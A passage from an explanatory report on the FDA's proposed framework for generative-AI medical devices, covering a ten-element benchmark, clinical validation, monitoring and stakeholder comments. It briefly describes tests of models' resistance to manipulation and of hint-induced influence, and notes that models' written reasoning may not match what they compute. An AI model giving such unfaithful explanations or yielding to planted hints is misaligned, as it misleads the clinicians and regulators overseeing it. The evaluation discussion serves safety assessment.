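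The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing products on them. It fears that a slight difference in how a company describes a product could bring a much heavier regulatory burden, and that companies would then design products around the boundaries rather than the risk. It also opposes treating functions for patients as riskier by default. It points out that a tool that prepares a patient for a later appointment differs from one that recommends changing a dose now, but the independence axis already separates those two tools.

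### The ten elements of the benchmark

The next step would be benchmarking, which means testing a product on many prepared cases outside real patient care. The FDA would test the finished product, not just the foundation model. For the kidney doctor's product, the test would cover the library of guidelines, the developer's instructions to the model, and any limits on what users may ask.

The agency proposes ten elements in four groups. Innolitics gives the fullest account of them, and the descriptions here simplify the FDA's wording.

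| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | Timely escalation, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
| Safety | Staying within its purpose | Resistance to manipulation and to gradual drift, without refusing proper requests |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and reasons to avoid a treatment |
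| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Useful follow-up questions, and no premature diagnosis |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Understandable language, empathy, coercive wording and automation bias |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Similar answers across repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations |
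| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Agentic ability | Planning and acting | Noticing errors in other software, and seeking human approval before irreversible steps |

Agentic systems carry out several steps on their own, such as reading a record, ordering a test and booking an appointment. The elements used would depend on a product's intended use and risk, so a product that only answers questions might skip the agentic tests.

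None of the ten elements requires a model to explain faithfully how it reached its advice. Testers could still find some hidden influences with hint tests, for example by adding a colleague's mistaken opinion to some of the kidney product's test questions. If the recommended dose changed to match the opinion, the product would fail on consistency, whatever reasons it gave.

An overall score could hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 cases, 40 of them about patients with failing kidneys. A product that gets 97% of the other cases right but only half of those 40 would still score about 95%. Regulators would therefore need to set a minimum score for each element and each important group of patients.

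The FDA would expect companies to set the pass criteria in advance and to use graders independent of both the product's maker and the developer of the underlying model. The grader could itself be a language model if it met the same conditions. Innolitics, which has advocated this since 2024, suggests that people could grade 1,000 of 10,000 reports and a model trained on their judgments could grade the rest. That would make large tests affordable. But a grader that shared the product's errors would mark them as correct, so people would have to keep checking a sample of the grades.

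A manufacturer normally derives its pass criteria from the device's design requirements, but Lenz points out that the FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for a product whose outputs vary. For example, a developer cannot test whether a summary of a patient's history is good enough until someone has decided what the summary must contain.

### Five ways to test a product in clinical conditions

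The FDA accepts that benchmarks may not show how a product performs in real use. It lists five forms of clinical confirmation, in rising order of rigour and of patients' exposure to the product:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the product answers questions based on past patients' data. Developers may add synthetic cases where real ones are scarce.
2. In a shadow deployment, the product runs in a working clinic, but its outputs are recorded and hidden from the people giving care.
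3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors present their symptoms to it.
4. In clinician adjudication, doctors judge its work on real cases, sometimes without knowing whose work it is.
5. In a prospective study, researchers follow new patients as the product is used, and may assign them to it at random.

A shadow deployment would show how well the kidney product handles incomplete records and hurried questions. It would not show whether doctors catch its wrong doses or ignore its correct ones, because doctors don't see its answers. Clinicians at Penda Health, for example, often disregarded sound advice. Only a study in which professionals respond to a product's advice can measure how they use it. The FDA does not think every device needs a prospective study, and it is probably right about low-risk functions.

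Companies also need a standard to compare their products with. DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two options from the FDA: the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or "a median clinician in practice". A product that matched the median could leave the patients of an excellent kidney specialist worse off, but help people who would otherwise see a weaker doctor or none. The agency also asks whether the comparison should be with generalists or specialists, and whether to assess the product alone or together with the clinician who uses it.

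Such comparisons need many cases when serious errors are rare. If clinicians make a serious error in 4% of cases and the product in 3%, the formula used earlier for colonoscopy gives

7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 5,300

cases in each group. Fewer might be enough if both handled the same cases. The FDA concedes that some of its proposed studies may not be large enough for the usual measures of effectiveness, and asks how companies should choose the sample size.

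### Accepting more uncertainty before release

*FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (Axios, 2026) quotes the FDA asking whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring after release. To monitor a product, the company could repeat the original benchmark at intervals, independent clinicians could review a sample of real conversations, and software could check for drift, a gradual decline in performance as patients or the product change.

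Innolitics strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before release tests one version of the product on one group of patients, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Monitoring continues for as long as people use the product, and it can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics concludes that companies would save money and the FDA would receive more evidence. Its argument leaves out the patients who receive bad advice while the evidence accumulates.

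Whether early release benefits patients overall depends on how quickly monitoring detects a bad product. Suppose a full trial would delay release by 12 months. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance that the product is good and prevents 10 serious injuries a month, and a 20% chance that it is bad and causes 30 a month until it is withdrawn. Early release then prevents an expected 0.8 × 10 × 12 = 96 injuries during those 12 months. If monitoring takes t months to detect a bad product that the trial would have stopped, early release also causes an expected 0.2 × 30 × t = 6t injuries. It is therefore better than waiting only if t is less than 16 months.

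Monitoring might easily meet that deadline when a wrong dose causes obvious illness within days, but perhaps not for slow harms like those Utah's reviews can miss. Repeating the benchmark would not help with a danger it never covered.

Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that she expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to monitor their own products. A company that finds a serious fault in its product may have to stop selling it, so it has a reason not to search thoroughly. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring because she thinks current standards are too loose. She thinks vendors should ensure that their products keep working well, but that they don't always do so.

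The FDA already allows something similar on a small scale. Its TEMPO pilot lets participating digital health companies release products without prior authorisation while they collect data from real use. One of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

### A confidential file on the underlying model

The FDA suggests a Foundation Model Device Master File to help companies that build medical products on another firm's foundation model. The model's developer would send information to the agency in confidence. If the developer agreed, medical companies could refer to that information in their applications without seeing it.

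In the same MedTech Dive article, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to an existing arrangement for drugs. The maker of a gel capsule can tell the FDA how it produces the capsule without revealing the process to the drug company that buys it.

The file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different groups of patients, its safeguards and whether audit logs are available. It could also include a commitment to give notice of updates, which may be the most useful item for a medical company. Filing would not mean the model was approved. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that each company would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

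The FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. A foundation model developer sells to customers in every industry, and medical companies may be a small part of its business. Preparing the file would take work, and a record of known failures could be used against the developer in court. Promising to announce updates in advance might also delay new versions to all its customers. Innolitics sees a possible commercial reason to take part, since a developer that made FDA review easier could win customers in medicine. Medical companies could strengthen that reason by refusing to buy a model without a file, but only if a comparable model that had a file were available.

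Even a complete file would address only the problem of secrecy. According to the FDA's 2024 background paper, developers typically cannot know everything in the enormous datasets they use. A file could list the sources of the training data without revealing that some contain an outdated dose.

The FDA is also considering how to handle updates. A company might only have to document its tests for some changes, but need permission in advance for others. A middle option is the predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA approves in advance the kinds of change a company may make and how the company will test them. This suits changes the company plans itself better than those its supplier makes without warning. Innolitics has suggested repeating a fixed test every night to catch unannounced changes by morning. The test would detect a change only if it affected the answers to the test's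 questions.

### Whether trials can replace an understanding of the model

The FDA's proposal reflects one side of an older dispute over whether medical AI must be explainable. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine rightly uses treatments whose mechanism nobody knows, provided that trials show they work. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without an agreed explanation of how it helps. On this view, a regulator should require good evidence that an AI system is accurate for a particular purpose, but not an explanation of how it works, because requiring one could deny patients a system that would help them.

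In the same year, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should be made with interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow. She opposed the common practice of using a black box and adding an explanation afterwards, because the explanation may not match what the model computed. The hint experiments found the same problem in the written reasoning of language models.

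The two positions differ most over untested cases. An expert can often see how an interpretable model will treat an unusual patient, and can notice before anyone is harmed that it ignores, say, kidney function. If the model is a black box, the expert has only earlier test results and must judge whether the new patient is similar enough to those already tested.

London's argument works well for drugs partly because a lithium tablet made next year will have the same composition as those used in the trial. For a generative model, the argument supports approving a fixed version for a defined use and testing it again after a change. It offers much less support for a product that answers any medical question and runs on whatever model the supplier currently provides. The FDA's emphasis on the finished product and its intended use is consistent with London's position, but accepting more uncertainty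 before release weakens the evidence that position depends on.

Rudin's argument is hard to apply to a whole generative product, because no interpretable model can hold an open-ended medical conversation as well as the leading language models. It is easier to apply to parts of the product. For example, a language model could collect the patient's details and a readable table from the drug label could set the dose, much as UpDoc's product combines conversation with a fixed protocol. A doctor could then check every step from the recorded kidney function to the dose. The language model might still record the kidney function wrongly, but that error would be much easier to find.

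Dividing the work in this way would not help when advice depends on weighing six conflicting studies, because no table contains the answer. In such cases, regulators must either rely on evidence of performance or forbid the use. The FDA could combine the two positions by asking developers of the riskiest functions to show that an interpretable method would not perform as well. The published accounts of its proposal do not mention this requirement.

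### How far software resembles a newly licensed doctor

An early version of ChatGPT passed the US medical licensing examination in 2023, according to DHInsights, but clinicians have not lost their jobs. A passing score means less for a model than for a person.

One is contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions during training. The FDA names this as a problem with public benchmarks, along with saturation, where so many models score near the maximum that the test no longer separates them, and questions that do not represent real patients. Suppose a model has seen 30% of the questions and answers 98% of those correctly, but only 80% of the rest. Its score is

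0.3 × 98 + 0.7 × 80 = 85.4

so it would clear a pass mark of 85% although it falls short of that on new questions. An independent body could write fresh questions and keep them secret, and the FDA asks whether outside organisations should maintain test data. Secret questions would also have to be replaced after use if the model's developer could record them during the test.

Models also fail in ways that examiners of human students have little reason to test. A student who can calculate a difficult dose can nearly always calculate an easy one, and will not change the answer because someone reworded the question. Examiners can therefore infer a lot from a few questions. A language model may get the difficult case right and the easy one wrong, so a test needs many more questions to support the same conclusion. The FDA's tests of repeated runs, rewording and deliberate manipulation partly address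 this objection.

A fault in a widely used model can also affect far more patients than one doctor's mistake. Suppose that 10,000 doctors each treat 100 patients with failing kidneys in a year, and that 1% of the doctors use a wrong dose. The mistake affects 10,000 patients out of a million. If all the doctors instead follow one model with a 1% chance of the same fault, the average number of patients affected is still 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that all million receive the wrong dose. A second opinion would not protect them if the second doctor used the same model.

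Licensing boards can tolerate a small risk that any one graduate is incompetent because each doctor treats few patients. A widely used model should have to meet a stricter standard, but neither axis of the FDA's grid measures how many people use a product. Wide use does have one advantage, because a fault repeated across thousands of similar patients is easier to detect than one doctor's bad habit, and the developer can correct it for everyone at once.

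Finally, a model can change more suddenly than a doctor. An update can improve its knowledge of cancer drugs and make its kidney advice worse, so the old examination result may no longer apply. The FDA's plan to repeat the benchmark would hold software to a stricter rule than many professionals, whose regulators seldom retest their skills.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as collecting relevant information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The objection is a useful warning against reading too much into a score, but the difference may be small in practice, since the FDA would also choose its tests according to a product's intended use. The FDA includes a test of whether a product stays within its purpose, because testing only the intended tasks would not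 be enough if users can ask about anything else.

### Responses from doctors, companies and patients

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, says the comments came from patients, providers and medical technology firms.

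*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these products. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. This position resembles the UK committee's principle. It is least convincing when a hospital uses a product outside its stated purpose or ignores a warning about a certain group of patients. The American Medical Association (AMA) calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation, and the FDA's grid is one attempt to provide it.

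The Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, model developers and employers, broadly supports rigorous testing but wants industry and standards bodies to help design it. Companies know their products' weaknesses better than the FDA does. They also have an interest in tests they can pass, so outside clinicians would need to help set the pass marks.

Industry and doctors had already disagreed over how the FDA should regulate generative AI after the agency's advisory meeting in November 2024. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, thought the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new routes to approval.

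Some critics are more concerned about products the proposal would not cover. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a charity for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants closer oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. Owens also considers general chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Stricter tests for medical products could increase the danger if higher prices or delayed releases led more patients to use general chatbots.

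### Legal authority and the next steps

The FDA deliberately left open whether it has the legal power to carry out these ideas. Lenz thinks the tests before release would fit the agency's existing procedures, but the monitoring might require new authority. Current quality rules require manufacturers to retest a device when they change its design, but a generative product's performance may drift without a design change. Lenz adds that the FDA has previously offered to accept less evidence before release in return for more afterwards, but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

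If the FDA lacks the authority, Congress would have to provide it. In the meantime, the agency can develop policy through individual decisions. Covington points out that the FDA approved the first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them. Developers may therefore learn what evidence the FDA expects from the first few generative products it clears rather than from a published rule.

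The government told MedTech Dive the responses will inform future guidance. Covington warns that the guidance could take months or years. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, said many companies are meanwhile focusing on administrative tools and other uses outside device regulation because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". If they all wait for guidance, the FDA will have few real products to try its tests on.
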